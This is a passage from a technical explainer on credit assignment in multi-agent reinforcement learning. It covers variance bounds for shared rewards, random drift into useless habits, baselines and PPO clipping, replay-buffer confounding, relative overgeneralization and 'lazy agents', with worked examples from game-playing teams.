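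*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) notes that agents often learn faster when each receives only its own reward, but can settle on poor policies in tasks that require cooperation. For example, a *Roller Champions* player rewarded only for its own goals would have little reason to pass.

### What the variance theorems cover

The coin flips in the jump example are independent and all the same size. Kuba and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing two estimates of an agent's gradient. The decentralised estimate weights the agent's action by the reward to expect from it, averaged over everything the teammates might do. The centralised estimate uses the reward to expect given what the teammates actually did at that moment. Both have the same average, but the centralised one varies more, by at most

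$$\mathrm{Var}[g_C^i]-\mathrm{Var}[g_D^i]\;\le\; \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\ne i}\epsilon_j^2\;\le\;(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

In this formula, n is the number of agents on the team (including agent i), γ is the discount, and B is the largest possible size of the gradient of the log-probability. Teammate j's local advantage is how much better or worse its action is than its average behaviour when everyone else's actions stay fixed. The largest absolute value this advantage can take is ε_j, and ε is the largest ε_j across the team.

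Kuba and colleagues first show that the extra variance comes from the gap between the two weights. Only the teammates' actions can cause this gap. They then show that the variance of the teammates' combined effect is at most the sum of their separate contributions, so the bound adds one term per teammate.

The bound grows linearly with the number of agents but quadratically with their local advantages, so one teammate whose choices can change the expected reward by 3 adds as much to the bound as nine teammates who can each change it by 1. The actual noise can be much lower than the bound. A teammate that almost always takes the same action adds little noise, even if its rare alternatives would sharply reduce the reward.

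In the jump example, the bound equals the actual variance. Suppose each teammate shoots left or right with equal probability, and one side always scores. Then ε is 0.5, and B is also 0.5 if the jump's score is the only number to adjust. A single step involves no discounting, so each teammate adds 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16 to the bound, which matches the variance calculated above.

In this calculation, the goals depend on the teammates' choices because the theorem assumes exact critics. If the goals depended on lucky bounces instead, an exact critic would already have averaged over the bounces, and the extra variance would be zero. An agent that learns from actual goals, without a critic, receives noise from its teammates' choices, the bounces, and everything that happens later in the match. So the theorem covers only part of the noise in the simplest methods, and it does not cover the systematic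 errors that an inaccurate critic can introduce.

Kapoor and colleagues analyse the remaining part. They hold the situation and everyone's current actions fixed and ask how much the estimated advantage still varies. In their version, each of M agents has its own reward and the team tries to maximise the total. The weight on agent i's action is a sum of estimates Â_ij, each of which says how the action affected agent j's future reward. The variance of this sum is

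$$\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat A_{ij}\Big] = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}[\hat A_{ij}] + 2\sum_{k<j}\mathrm{Cov}[\hat A_{ij},\hat A_{ik}]$$

The covariances measure whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Kapoor and colleagues replace each covariance with the largest value it could have. If the variances are similar, the resulting bound grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, not roughly linearly as they write. If every variance equals v, the first sum is Mv and the covariance terms add M(M − 1)v, for a total of M²v. With ten agents, the bound is 100v rather than 10v.

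Linear growth requires the covariances to be close to zero, as they are with independent coin flips. If every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ, the variance is Mv(1 + (M − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises the variance for ten agents from 10v to 19v. Teammates who chase the same ball will often do well or badly together, so their noise could grow faster than linearly. It could also grow more slowly, for instance if one player's success comes at another's expense.

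Faster growth in variance is not always harmful. If all M agents receive the same number and the program adds the copies, the variance grows with M², but the signal grows with M, so the ratio of signal to standard deviation stays the same. Learning gets harder because each additional teammate adds new randomness of its own.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on how much variance an agent avoids by leaving irrelevant agents' rewards out of its update. It reports that this reduction is greater than zero under mild conditions and increases as the omitted rewards become more variable. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) approximates the total variance as the agent's own noise plus a fixed amount per teammate, and reports this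 linear growth in a controlled congestion game.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compared the noise in the shared reward with the noise in an estimate of each agent's own contribution, using teams of language models before training. For agents in one of the team's roles, the individual estimate had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in a team of three, 0.15 in a team of six and 0.09 in a team of nine. These ratios do not show how much of the change came from more noise in the shared reward and how much from less noise in the individual estimate.

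### Teammates can help before they hinder

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the smallest team does not always learn best, so teammates do more than add noise. The paper's simplest game has two locations, a switch and a reward. Visiting the switch earns nothing, but makes the reward available to whoever visits the other location. An agent on its own has to learn that an unrewarded visit to the switch leads to a later reward, whereas an agent on a team can stay at the switch and receive a share as soon as a teammate collects the reward.

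Radke and colleagues calculate how likely this is. If each teammate is away from the reward location with probability ζ, the chance that at least one of n − 1 teammates is there is

$$1-\zeta^{\,n-1}$$

For ζ = 0.75, this is 25% with one teammate and about 76% with five. They conclude that larger teams make visiting the switch more attractive.

The calculation proves less than that, because the chance is the same wherever the agent is. A larger team would increase the reward for standing somewhere useless just as much, which is also false credit. Visiting the switch is better only because the reward runs out if no agent does.

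Their experiments do show that a teammate can help. When they added two useless locations to the game and trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. In larger teams, agents learned more similar values for different actions. The agents in these teams also went to the switch too often and to the reward too rarely, although one agent at the switch was enough.

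Radke and colleagues explain the decline with a second theorem, which shows that the information in the reward tends to zero as the team grows. In their set-up, each agent receives the team's average reward. The average of many independent rewards hardly varies, so agents in a very large team receive nearly the same reward at every moment, whatever they do.

This argument depends on averaging the rewards, but in *Roller Champions* every player receives the full amount, and in the jump example the agent receives the sum, which varies more as the team grows. The theorem also concerns the information in the whole team's actions, while credit assignment depends on the information the reward provides about one agent. The proof also contains two errors. It gives the variance of the average as σ²/√n, although for independent rewards it is σ²/n, and its formula for the information falls without limit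 instead of approaching zero.

As a team grows, its shared reward becomes a weaker signal of how well any one agent did, whether the team adds its agents' rewards or averages them. If n agents earn independent rewards of similar size, each agent's reward accounts for only 1/n of the variance in the team's reward.

Radke and colleagues may have seen a result of this in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples grow only if the nearby river is clean, but cleaning it earns no points directly. They trained agents with PPO for 160 million steps in each of ten trials. Teams of two and four did best. In a team of four, one agent cleaned the upper half of the river, another cleaned the lower half, and the other two picked apples.

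Teams of six consistently had three cleaners and three pickers. In the trial that Radke and colleagues mapped, two of the cleaners worked on the same stretch of river, and this overlap did not produce significantly more apples. The team earned less than the team of four. Agents also tended to behave more randomly as the teams grew.

The lower reward is weak evidence of bad credit assignment, because the team's reward is an average. Six agents sharing one orchard may each get fewer apples than four agents would, even if all six have learned perfectly. The duplicated cleaning is stronger evidence, because four agents managed with two cleaners, so the third cleaner could have picked apples instead. It kept cleaning while receiving a share of the apples that others picked.

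That third cleaner's behavior may be the closest thing to a superstition in these experiments, but Radke and colleagues do not report whether the team would have picked fewer apples if that cleaner had stood still.

### When the decisive action is hidden

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task in which the most important action goes unseen, whereas in Cleanup an agent can see a nearby teammate cleaning. Two agents move around a small grid, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both receive another 1.0 if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn this larger reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it, and the second must find it.

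The second agent cannot tell whether its teammate dropped the key or never had it, so Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift. When the shared reward arrives, the first agent may be wandering around the grid, many steps after dropping the key, so the update credits the wandering along with the drop.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including several designed for credit assignment in teams. They ran each one from ten random starting points, with 32 copies of the game in parallel and 10,000 episodes in each copy. With all nine, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents stopped dropping the key entirely. Agents trained with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, learned to open their own doors but almost never gave up the key.

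Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem, but telling each agent its own last action helped. The agents already had a form of memory, so they could then keep track of having dropped the key. With this change, agents trained with a plain policy-gradient method opened both doors much more often than random agents, though their success varied greatly. Agents trained with MAPPO and the other two team algorithms tested this way still failed.

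The version published in 2026 reports further experiments with the successful method. Giving the agents only their previous action was enough, and giving them their last eight worked about as well, but shuffling the order of those eight reduced success almost to zero. Malenfant and Richards also found that an extra reward for dropping the key after using it sped up learning, while a penalty for holding on to the key made the agents avoid it altogether. With only the shared reward, the agents sometimes still cooperated, but much less often.

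Malenfant and Richards suspect that noise from unrewarded agents overwhelmed the learning signal in the algorithms that learn a joint estimate of the team's future reward. Their experiments do not isolate this cause, because the task also has a long delay and a reward that agents rarely reach by chance, and the policy-gradient agents that succeeded faced the same shared reward as the agents that failed. They measured an error in which an action that causes the reward gets too little credit for the agent to keep doing it. They did not look for the opposite error, in which the reward reinforces useless habits.

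## Why a chance association can last

The false credit for a useless jump would cancel out if the agent kept the same policy for long enough, but training changes the policy after every batch. An early run of luck therefore changes what the agent does next, and the basic policy-gradient update has no mechanism for undoing that change. Sometimes the errors do not cancel even on average, because past behaviour has made a useless action or an irrelevant observation coincide with reward.

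### Drift

Suppose again that an agent can jump or stand still while its teammate scores in half of all matches. Even after a lucky run has raised the probability of jumping to 90%, the average update to the jump's score is zero. The score therefore follows a random walk, with no tendency to return to where it began.

The pushes also get smaller as the habit gets stronger. If π is the probability of jumping, the typical push in one match is 0.5√(π(1 − π)). The table assumes that the program updates the policy after every match with a step size of 0.1. The last column shows the average push if jumping lowered the chance of a goal by 0.02.

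| Probability of jumping | Typical push on the jump's score | Typical change in the probability | Average push if jumping does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 percentage points | −0.005 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.27 percentage points | −0.0018 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.01 percentage points | −0.0002 |

At 99%, each jump moves the score by only 0.005. Standing still would move it by 0.495, but the agent does that in one match out of 100. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gives the general rule for any number of actions. The combined size of all the score changes is proportional to

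$$|w|\,\sqrt{1-2P+C}$$

where w is the reward minus the baseline, P is the probability of the action the agent took, and C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all its actions. For the agent that jumps 99% of the time, the square root is about 0.014 after a jump and 1.4 after standing still.

Treating the walk as continuous gives a rough idea of the time involved. Starting from 50%, the agent takes about 2,400 matches on average to drift above 90% or below 10%. With 25 teammates instead of one, the reward is noisier and the drift takes only about 100 matches. Once the agent jumps 90% of the time, it is roughly an even bet whether it will reach 99% or return to 50% first. It will return to 50% eventually, but the average wait is infinite because some walks wander so far before coming back. (The average probability, unlike the average score, does slip back toward 50%, but at 99% it slips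 by less than a millionth per match.)

A similar process in biology is genetic drift, in which a gene that makes no difference to survival becomes common by luck. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) works out the parallel for an agent with two actions. The difference between the actions' average rewards acts like natural selection, and the noise in the updates acts like genetic drift. If the average rewards are equal, only the noise remains. The paper's equations describe the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update. For a policy like this one, it divides the update by the probability of the action taken, so its steps do not shrink in the same way.

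The last column of the table shows that a harmful habit can also persist, because the correction at 99% is 25 times weaker than at 50%. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove a related result for the plain update in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. An agent can stay close to its initial performance for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. In their simulations with ten actions, the best action started at 2% or 3%, and its probability approached 100% only after a long plateau.

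### Entropy bonuses

A common remedy is to reward the policy for staying random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

With two actions, it is highest at 50% each and zero when the agent always does the same thing. An entropy bonus adds τH to the reward that training maximises, where τ sets the strength of the bonus. For the jumping agent, this adds the following push to the jump's score:

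$$-\tau\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The push is negative when the probability of jumping is above 50%, positive when it is below 50% and zero at exactly 50%, so it moves the probability back toward 50%, which the random walk does not do. But the push can be weak. With τ = 0.01 and a 90% probability of jumping, it is −0.002 per match, while the typical noise is 0.15, so the effect of the bonus would take several thousand matches to stand out.

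A stronger bonus works faster but also weakens useful habits. If an action adds δ to the expected reward, the bonus and the reward balance when the probability π of taking the action satisfies log(π/(1 − π)) = δ/τ. For a useless action, π is always 50%. For an action that adds 0.02, π is 88% with τ = 0.01 but only 55% with τ = 0.1, so with the stronger bonus the agent takes the useful action only slightly more often than a useless one, even though it can tell them apart.

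*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the entropy bonus keeps every action's probability from shrinking to zero, at least when updates are noise-free. As an action's probability π approaches zero, −log π grows without limit, so the bonus for trying the action eventually outweighs any difference in reward and the action's score stops falling.

### How an early lead grows

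Adding a third, worse action to jumping and standing still favours whichever of those two useless actions is already more likely. Suppose the agent jumps 50% of the time, stands still 30% of the time and blocks its own striker 20% of the time. The team scores in 50% of matches after either of the first two actions and in 30% after the third, so its average is 0.46 and the first two actions each have an advantage of 0.04. The average push on each action's score is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 for jumping and 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 for standing still. Jumping therefore becomes more likely relative to standing still, even though the two are equally good, because its score rises faster.

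Mei and colleagues call this effect "self-reinforcing" and argue that a policy eventually chooses only one of two equally good actions. By their formula, the more common action's lead grows only while both actions are better than the policy's average. If the agent also had a much better action, the more common of the two useless actions would lose probability faster than the other. In their main theorem, they prove that the plain update eventually settles on the best action, assuming that no two actions are equally good. A useless jump and standing still are equally good, so the theorem does not rule out a lasting habit of jumping.

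A baseline that is too low can also make an agent commit to an action early. Suppose the striker has improved and now scores in half of all matches, while the critic still predicts 10%. The weight w is then 0.9 after a goal and −0.1 otherwise, or 0.4 on average. For an agent that already jumps 90% of the time, a weight of 0.4 raises the jump's score by 0.04 after a jump and lowers it by 0.36 after standing still. These changes average zero, but nine matches out of ten strengthen the habit, and each one makes the agent less likely to stand still, which is what would weaken it. If the baseline is too high and the weight is −0.4, the signs reverse and most matches weaken the habit, even though the average and variance of the changes are the same.

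In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this difference with single agents. In one test, an agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one above and one below the value that minimises variance, chosen so that the updates had equal variance. In 15 runs with the low baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic and sometimes settled on the action worth 0.7. With the high baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action, though learning could be slower.

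In a second test, the agent had two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was fixed at −1, so every action it took became more likely. The share of runs that got stuck on the worthless action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%, with 100 runs at each size. Both tests used the natural policy gradient, which can get stuck permanently. Chung and colleagues prove that the plain policy gradient eventually reaches the better action in the two-action case, but they found that it could stay near the worse one for a long time.

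Another experiment used a 10 × 10 maze of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was the furthest away. Agents with lower baselines became predictable sooner, and those with the lowest got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in time.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's true average reward as the baseline prevents permanent failure. Once an agent almost always takes the same action, that action's reward is almost equal to the average, so repeating it barely changes the policy. The variance can still be unlimited with this baseline, and the paper concludes that baselines help mainly by making updates less aggressive. When rewards are noisy, however, the proof requires a step size proportional to the true advantage of the action taken, which would be zero for a useless action and is not available to the training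 program.

PPO's limit on each update can deepen a habit too. Experiments that reward language models at random show this most clearly, because no answer can cause the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained a mathematics model with a coin flip deciding the reward for each answer. The model's entropy, the randomness of its choices, fell steadily with PPO's limit and rose without it, even though the limit had affected at most 0.2% of the tokens (word fragments) the model wrote. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same fall in entropy in three families of language models.

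Park and colleagues trace the fall in entropy to the upper limit. With the usual setting of 0.2, PPO stops crediting an action once its probability has risen by a fifth. An action at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, so a lucky reward can raise its probability only slightly. An action at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so the limit never reduces its credit from a lucky reward. The lower limit similarly protects rare actions from bad luck, but the upper limit had the larger effect in the experiments. When the researchers started from a network with random weights, whose choices were nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant. If game-playing agents behave in the same way, the limit could strengthen a superstition that had already formed but would not start one.

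### When old data misleads

Some methods learn the value of each action directly, often by training many times on past matches stored in a replay buffer. These stored matches can make a useless action look good or bad if the agent and its teammates changed their behavior at the same time.

Suppose the buffer holds 2,000 matches. In the older half, the agent jumped 80% of the time, and its inexperienced teammate scored in 10% of matches. In the newer half, the agent jumped 20% of the time, and the teammate scored in 50%. Jumping never affected the chance of a goal.

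| Matches | Goals after jumping | Goals after standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Older half | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Newer half | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Whole buffer | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

Jumping makes no difference within either half of the buffer. But an agent that learns from the pooled matches will value jumping at 0.18 and standing still at 0.42, because most of the jumps come from the period when its teammate was bad. If the agent had happened to jump more as its teammate improved, it would have learned to jump instead.

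Collecting 2 million matches in the same proportions would give the same two values with more certainty. Comparing matches from the same period would help, for instance by giving the network the age of each match as an input or by deleting the older half. The error fades as old matches leave the buffer, unless the teammate keeps improving while the agent keeps jumping less. PPO largely avoids this problem because it discards its data after each round of updates, and the policies stay fixed while it collects the next batch.

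Deleting old data has its own drawback, since the agent may lose its only experience of actions it no longer takes. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can keep a single agent on the worse of two options. The agent has to track three features with a network that has room for only two. Under its current choice, two of the features never appear together, so merging them does no harm. The other choice requires telling them apart, so with the features merged it gives a reward of −0.5, compared with 0 for the current choice, and the agent avoids it. If the agent switched and the network adapted, the other choice would give 0.5.

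This agent is not superstitious, because the alternative really is worse until the network changes. But more data from its current policy will not make it switch. Shi and colleagues prove that a replay buffer can, if it gives the neglected alternative enough weight in training. So a buffer can protect an agent from one kind of error while exposing it to another.

### Habits that create false cues

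Even without old data, an agent's own routine can make an irrelevant observation predict reward. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. Trained agents took one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once on a path, they could choose the goal from their location alone, and they stopped using the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer pick the right goal.

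Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studied whether the advantage function reduces reliance on such false cues. His main example is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key and earns 1 for reaching the door with it, minus a small penalty for each step. It can see its location and whether it has the key. An agent that picks up the key first always has it when it reaches the door, so the network can rely on location alone.

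Suau defines confounding by comparing the reward that follows an observation during the agent's normal behaviour with the reward that would follow if someone set that observation by hand, without fixing anything the agent ignores. In normal behaviour, being next to the door predicts a reward of 1. If someone placed the agent there, it might not have the key, and moving to the door could earn nothing.

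He then shows that the advantage can be written as

$$A = (1-P)\,(Q-\tilde Q)$$

Here Q is the future reward expected from taking a particular action in a particular situation. P is how often this combination occurs among all the combinations that look the same to the network, and Q̃ is the average future reward of the others. The more common a combination is among them, the closer its advantage is to zero.

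Suppose the network uses only the agent's location. The table gives Suau's figures for moving right when the agent is next to the door, first for an agent that acts at random and then for one that picks the best action 90% of the time.

| | Random agent | Agent that is 90% optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having the key there | 83.2% | 99.9% |
| Future reward with the key | 1 | 1 |
| Future reward without the key | 0 | 0 |
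| Advantage with the key | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Advantage without the key | −0.695 | −0.994 |

If training uses the raw future reward, every success gets a weight of 1 and every failure a weight of 0, so the successes keep reinforcing "move right at this location" and the rare failures do not correct it. If training uses the advantage, routine successes get a weight close to 0, and each failure strongly discourages moving right without the key.

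Suau tested this in the corridor and two mazes from the earlier paper, using PPO and REINFORCE with ten random seeds. Agents trained on the advantage did well in normal play and when he forced them off their usual path, for instance by starting them next to the door without the key. Agents trained on the raw reward did poorly off their usual path. In the corridor, their choices also depended less on whether they had the key than the choices of agents trained on the advantage did.

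Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which can cancel this benefit. In the corridor, agents trained this way failed the test, probably because rescaling makes the advantages of routine successes large again when almost every advantage in a batch is tiny. Suau suspects that rescaling is why the PPO agents in the earlier paper failed even though they used advantages. Larger batches helped agents trained on the raw reward in two of the three environments.

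These results come from single agents in three small environments built to expose the problem, and Suau does not claim that using the advantage guarantees that an agent learns the right cues. Subtracting a baseline also leaves the average update unchanged, so it can help only because real updates use limited samples. Policy confounding also differs from the useless jump. Walking to the door does earn the reward when the agent has the key, but the agent relies on the wrong cue when deciding to walk there. The Invest agent may have made both mistakes, if it also used its corner to track time. Teammates' habits could create similar false cues, but Suau did not test teams.

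### When a teammate learns to respond

In a team, a useless habit can also become useful. Suppose the opponents always leave one side of their goal open, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right. The keeper can see which side is open, and the striker can see the keeper but not the opening. At first the striker picks a side at random and scores half the time, whatever the keeper does.

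The keeper's tendency to jump can drift separately in the two situations. Suppose it starts jumping, by chance, 80% of the time when the left side is open and 20% of the time when the right side is open. Jumping is still useless to the team, but the striker can now score 80% of the time by shooting left after a jump and right otherwise, so training teaches it to do so.

Once the striker responds in this way, the keeper's jump actually helps the team. When the left side is open, the team scores if the keeper jumps and misses if it does not. Training therefore makes the keeper jump whenever the left side is open and stand still whenever the right side is, until the team scores nearly every time. The players now share a convention that a jump means left. The opposite convention would have worked equally well, and they settled on this one only because of the early drift. If either player abandoned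 it alone, the team would score less often.

This complicates the replacement test for superstition, because the result depends on whether the teammates keep their policies or have time to adapt. The table shows how often the team in this example would score.

| Striker | Keeper jumps as before | Keeper never jumps, striker's policy fixed | Keeper never jumps, striker retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
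| Ignores the jump and cannot see the open side | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Relies on the jump and cannot see the open side | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Relies on the jump but could learn to see the open side | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Testing with the striker's policy fixed shows whether the jump currently contributes to goals. By that standard, the jump is a superstition only in the first row. Retraining the striker shows whether the team needs the jump at all, and in the third row it does not. "Removing the jump made no difference" could describe either the first row or the third, so researchers who report that result also have to state whether they retrained the striker.

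Retraining also needs a comparison team whose keeper still jumps and whose striker gets the same extra training. Otherwise, gains from the extra practice could hide the loss of a useful signal. For the case in the first row, the comparison would also show whether the striker was about to learn what the jump means.

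## Shared penalties and agents that stop acting

An agent that tries something new while a teammate makes a mistake is penalized for its own attempt. If the attempt and the mistake are unrelated, this false blame averages out over many matches, as the false credit for a useless jump does. A negative reward doesn't by itself discourage an action, because the update first subtracts the baseline. Losing 1 point when the critic predicted a loss of 1 has no effect.

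When an attempt works only if the teammate cooperates, the blame does not average out. For example, if nobody runs onto a risky pass, the opponents may take the ball and score. As long as the teammate moves at random, passing really does lower the team's expected reward.

### How the best action can look worst

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this problem in very small games. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff. These are the payoffs in their "climbing game":

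| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents play A. But if agent 2 is still exploring and picks each action a third of the time, agent 1 earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from A, −5.67 from B and 1.67 from C, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculate in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. Agent 1 therefore gets its lowest average from A, the action needed for the best result. Agent 2 has a similar difficulty, with averages of −6.33 from A, −7.67 from B and 3.67 from C.

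Claus and Boutilier trained agents on this game with Q-learning, which estimates each action's value. Both agents soon settled on C, for a payoff of 5. While agent 2 played C, agent 1 learned that switching to B raised the payoff to 6. Agent 2 then switched to B too, which raised it to 7. They stayed on B because the team receives a penalty of 30 when one agent switches to A and the other stays on B.

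Neither agent has a reason to move to A first. If agent 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C, A becomes agent 1's best action only when agent 2 plays A more than 61% of the time. With the roles reversed, the threshold is 65%.

This problem is called relative overgeneralization. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines it as agents preferring a worse stable outcome to a better one because each agent's action in the worse outcome does better against arbitrary choices by its partner.

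Relative overgeneralization is not superstition, because Agent 1's estimate of −6.33 is correct for the partner it has at the time. More data would only make the estimate more precise. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem remains without sampling error, using two agents that each move around a ring of four positions. The team does best when both stand at position 2, but an agent there loses 10 if its partner slips to a neighbouring position. Standing together at position 4 gives a smaller reward but is safer. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents exact values instead of estimates from samples, and ordinary agents still mostly settled on position 4.

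In a second game by Claus and Boutilier, two agents each choose A, B or C. They receive 10 if both play A or both play C, 2 if both play B, a penalty k if one plays A and the other plays C, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner that chooses at random, A earns (10 + k)/3 on average and B earns 2/3, so B looks better once k falls below −8. In the experiments, larger penalties made the agents less likely to end up earning 10. This held even for agents that could see and record their partner's actions, because they still averaged each action's value based on how often the partner had played each of its actions.

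The outcome also depends on how quickly the agents stop exploring. With k at −100, Matignon and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning 1,000 times with each of several exploration schedules. The share of runs that found the best result was 0% with the fastest reduction in exploration, 97% with a much slower one, and 73% with one slightly slower still.

Agents may avoid relying on a partner even in larger tasks. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), which generates tasks that require teamwork, confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to choose a non-cooperative option whenever one is available. It does not test whether penalties are the reason.

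### Lazy agents

A skilled teammate can also discourage an agent from exploring. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. One agent learns a useful policy first, and the other stops exploring because its attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team's reward. In their example, credited to Hausknecht (2016), one player on a two-player football team has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so it learns not to shoot.

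Suppose the team scores 10% of the time when the weaker player shoots and 30% of the time when it passes. If the player shoots half the time and passes half the time, the average push on its action score for shooting is 0.25 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.05. This is ten times as large as the push on the slightly useful action in the earlier jump example, so the player will learn to pass fairly quickly. Once it shoots only 1% of the time, it gets very little practice at shooting. Each update that discouraged shooting was correct at the time, but with practice the player might have scored on half its shots.

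Sunehag and colleagues found lazy agents when a single network chose both players' actions, and also in one version of the game Fetch. In Fetch, two players carry objects through a maze, and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. A single corridor connects the two ends of the maze in this version, so a clumsy player can presumably block a competent one. Lazy agents appeared there even with the paper's own method, which splits the team's predicted reward into a part for each player, when each player had a separate network. When the players shared one network and received a label for their role, they learned the task perfectly. The published comparisons measure team reward, not how active each player was.

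Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), who trained simulated footballers in teams of two, mention the same risk in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. They gave each player small individual rewards to help it explore, and adjusted the weights on these rewards according to which players won matches. The players progressed from chasing the ball to cooperating, but the study did not isolate the effect of the individual rewards on laziness.

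Later writers use the term "lazy agent" more loosely. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a different mechanism, in which an agent becomes complacent because it cannot tell how much it contributed to the reward. If an agent's actions don't affect the team's reward, the average update favours neither idling nor acting. The agent could still become idle through random drift in its policy, or because acting carries a small penalty.

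The replacement test separates the discouraged footballer from a superstitious one. If the weaker player shot instead of passing, and its teammate kept the same policy, the team would score less often. Passing therefore helps earn the reward, unlike a superstitious jump. The discouraged player is right about its present effect on the team, and its only mistake may be to underestimate what it could learn to do. Sunehag and colleagues treat "spurious" rewards as a separate problem. An agent receives these because of teammates' behaviour it cannot see, so they are closer to the source of superstition.

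### Why the Roller Champions players may have stopped

In *Roller Champions*, the agents ended up taking no actions when the developers used penalties without action masking. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* doesn't explain why this happened, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

One possible explanation for the inactivity is that players were penalised for their opponents' goals. The penalty alone does not explain it, because players who stood still were penalised too. But it would favour inaction if early attempts to play helped the opponents, for example because untrained players tended to lose the ball near their own goal. Under self-play, both teams could have become passive together. With neither team scoring, there would have been almost no rewards left to learn from.

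Matignon and colleagues simulated 270 small actuators moving an object across a surface. Every agent earned 10 when the object reached its goal and lost 50 when it touched either of two edges. With ordinary Q-learning, the agents sometimes avoided the edges by moving the object in circles instead of toward the goal. After 300 trials, they still needed about 20 steps to reach the goal, when about three would have been enough.

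Another possibility is that players chose impossible actions so often that they seldom got through all the checkpoints and scored. This would explain slow learning, but it should happen with or without penalties, and the developers report inaction only with penalties.

The players may instead have used impossible actions to do nothing, since none of the nine actions is "do nothing". A player that appeared to be idle could have been trying to throw a ball it did not have. If penalties made passivity attractive, impossible actions were an easy way to be passive, and masking would have removed that option. This explanation fits both the role of the penalties and the improvement after masking, although a masked player could still stay idle by braking. A count of the actions the players chose before masking would test the explanation, but the developers published none.

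Superstition is a fourth possible explanation, since some actions may by chance have preceded more conceded goals than others. But false blame makes actions more or less likely at random, so it could have suppressed every useful action at once only through considerable bad luck or in combination with one of the other mechanisms.

The effect of penalties on the later, masked players is better documented, and much of it follows from the size of the rewards. A one-point goal gives the scoring team a reward of 2 and the other team a penalty of 2m, where m is the penalty multiplier. If two equal teams each score half the time, the average reward is 1 − m.

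The multiplier m also affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a team can either score a certain one-point goal, for a reward of 2, or try another lap for a three-point goal, for a reward of 6. If the lap fails, the opponents score a one-point goal and the team receives −2m. The extra lap is worth trying if its chance of success is above (2 + 2m)/(6 + 2m). The table leaves out the checkpoint rewards.

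| Multiplier | Average reward for equal teams | Chance of success needed for another lap | Multi-point goals in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 33% | Learned very quickly |
| 0.5 (half penalty) | 0.5 | 43% | Tried often |
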